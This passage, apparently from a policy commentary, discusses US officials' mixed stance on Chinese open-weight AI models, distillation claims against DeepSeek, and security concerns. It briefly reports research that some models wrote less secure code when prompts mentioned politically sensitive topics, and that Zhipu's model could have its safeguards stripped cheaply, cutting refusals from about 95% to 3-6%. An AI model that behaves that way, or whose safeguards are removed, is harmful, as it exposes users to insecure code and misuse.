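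White House advisers have wanted both to punish extraction and to encourage open models. David Sacks, then the President's AI adviser, said in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Six months later the administration's AI Action Plan called for a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote in July 2026 that he was surprised Beijing still let Moonshot release such a capable model openly.

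The chairmen also want to limit Chinese models for security reasons that apply however the developers built them. They cite researchers who found that some models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. They also report that someone could strip most of the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for about $4,400, cutting its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

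The first finding gives companies good reason to test a Chinese model before using it to write software. The second does little to justify stopping Tallgrass from answering questions about spare parts, because criminals can download Zhipu's weights whether or not American businesses may use them.
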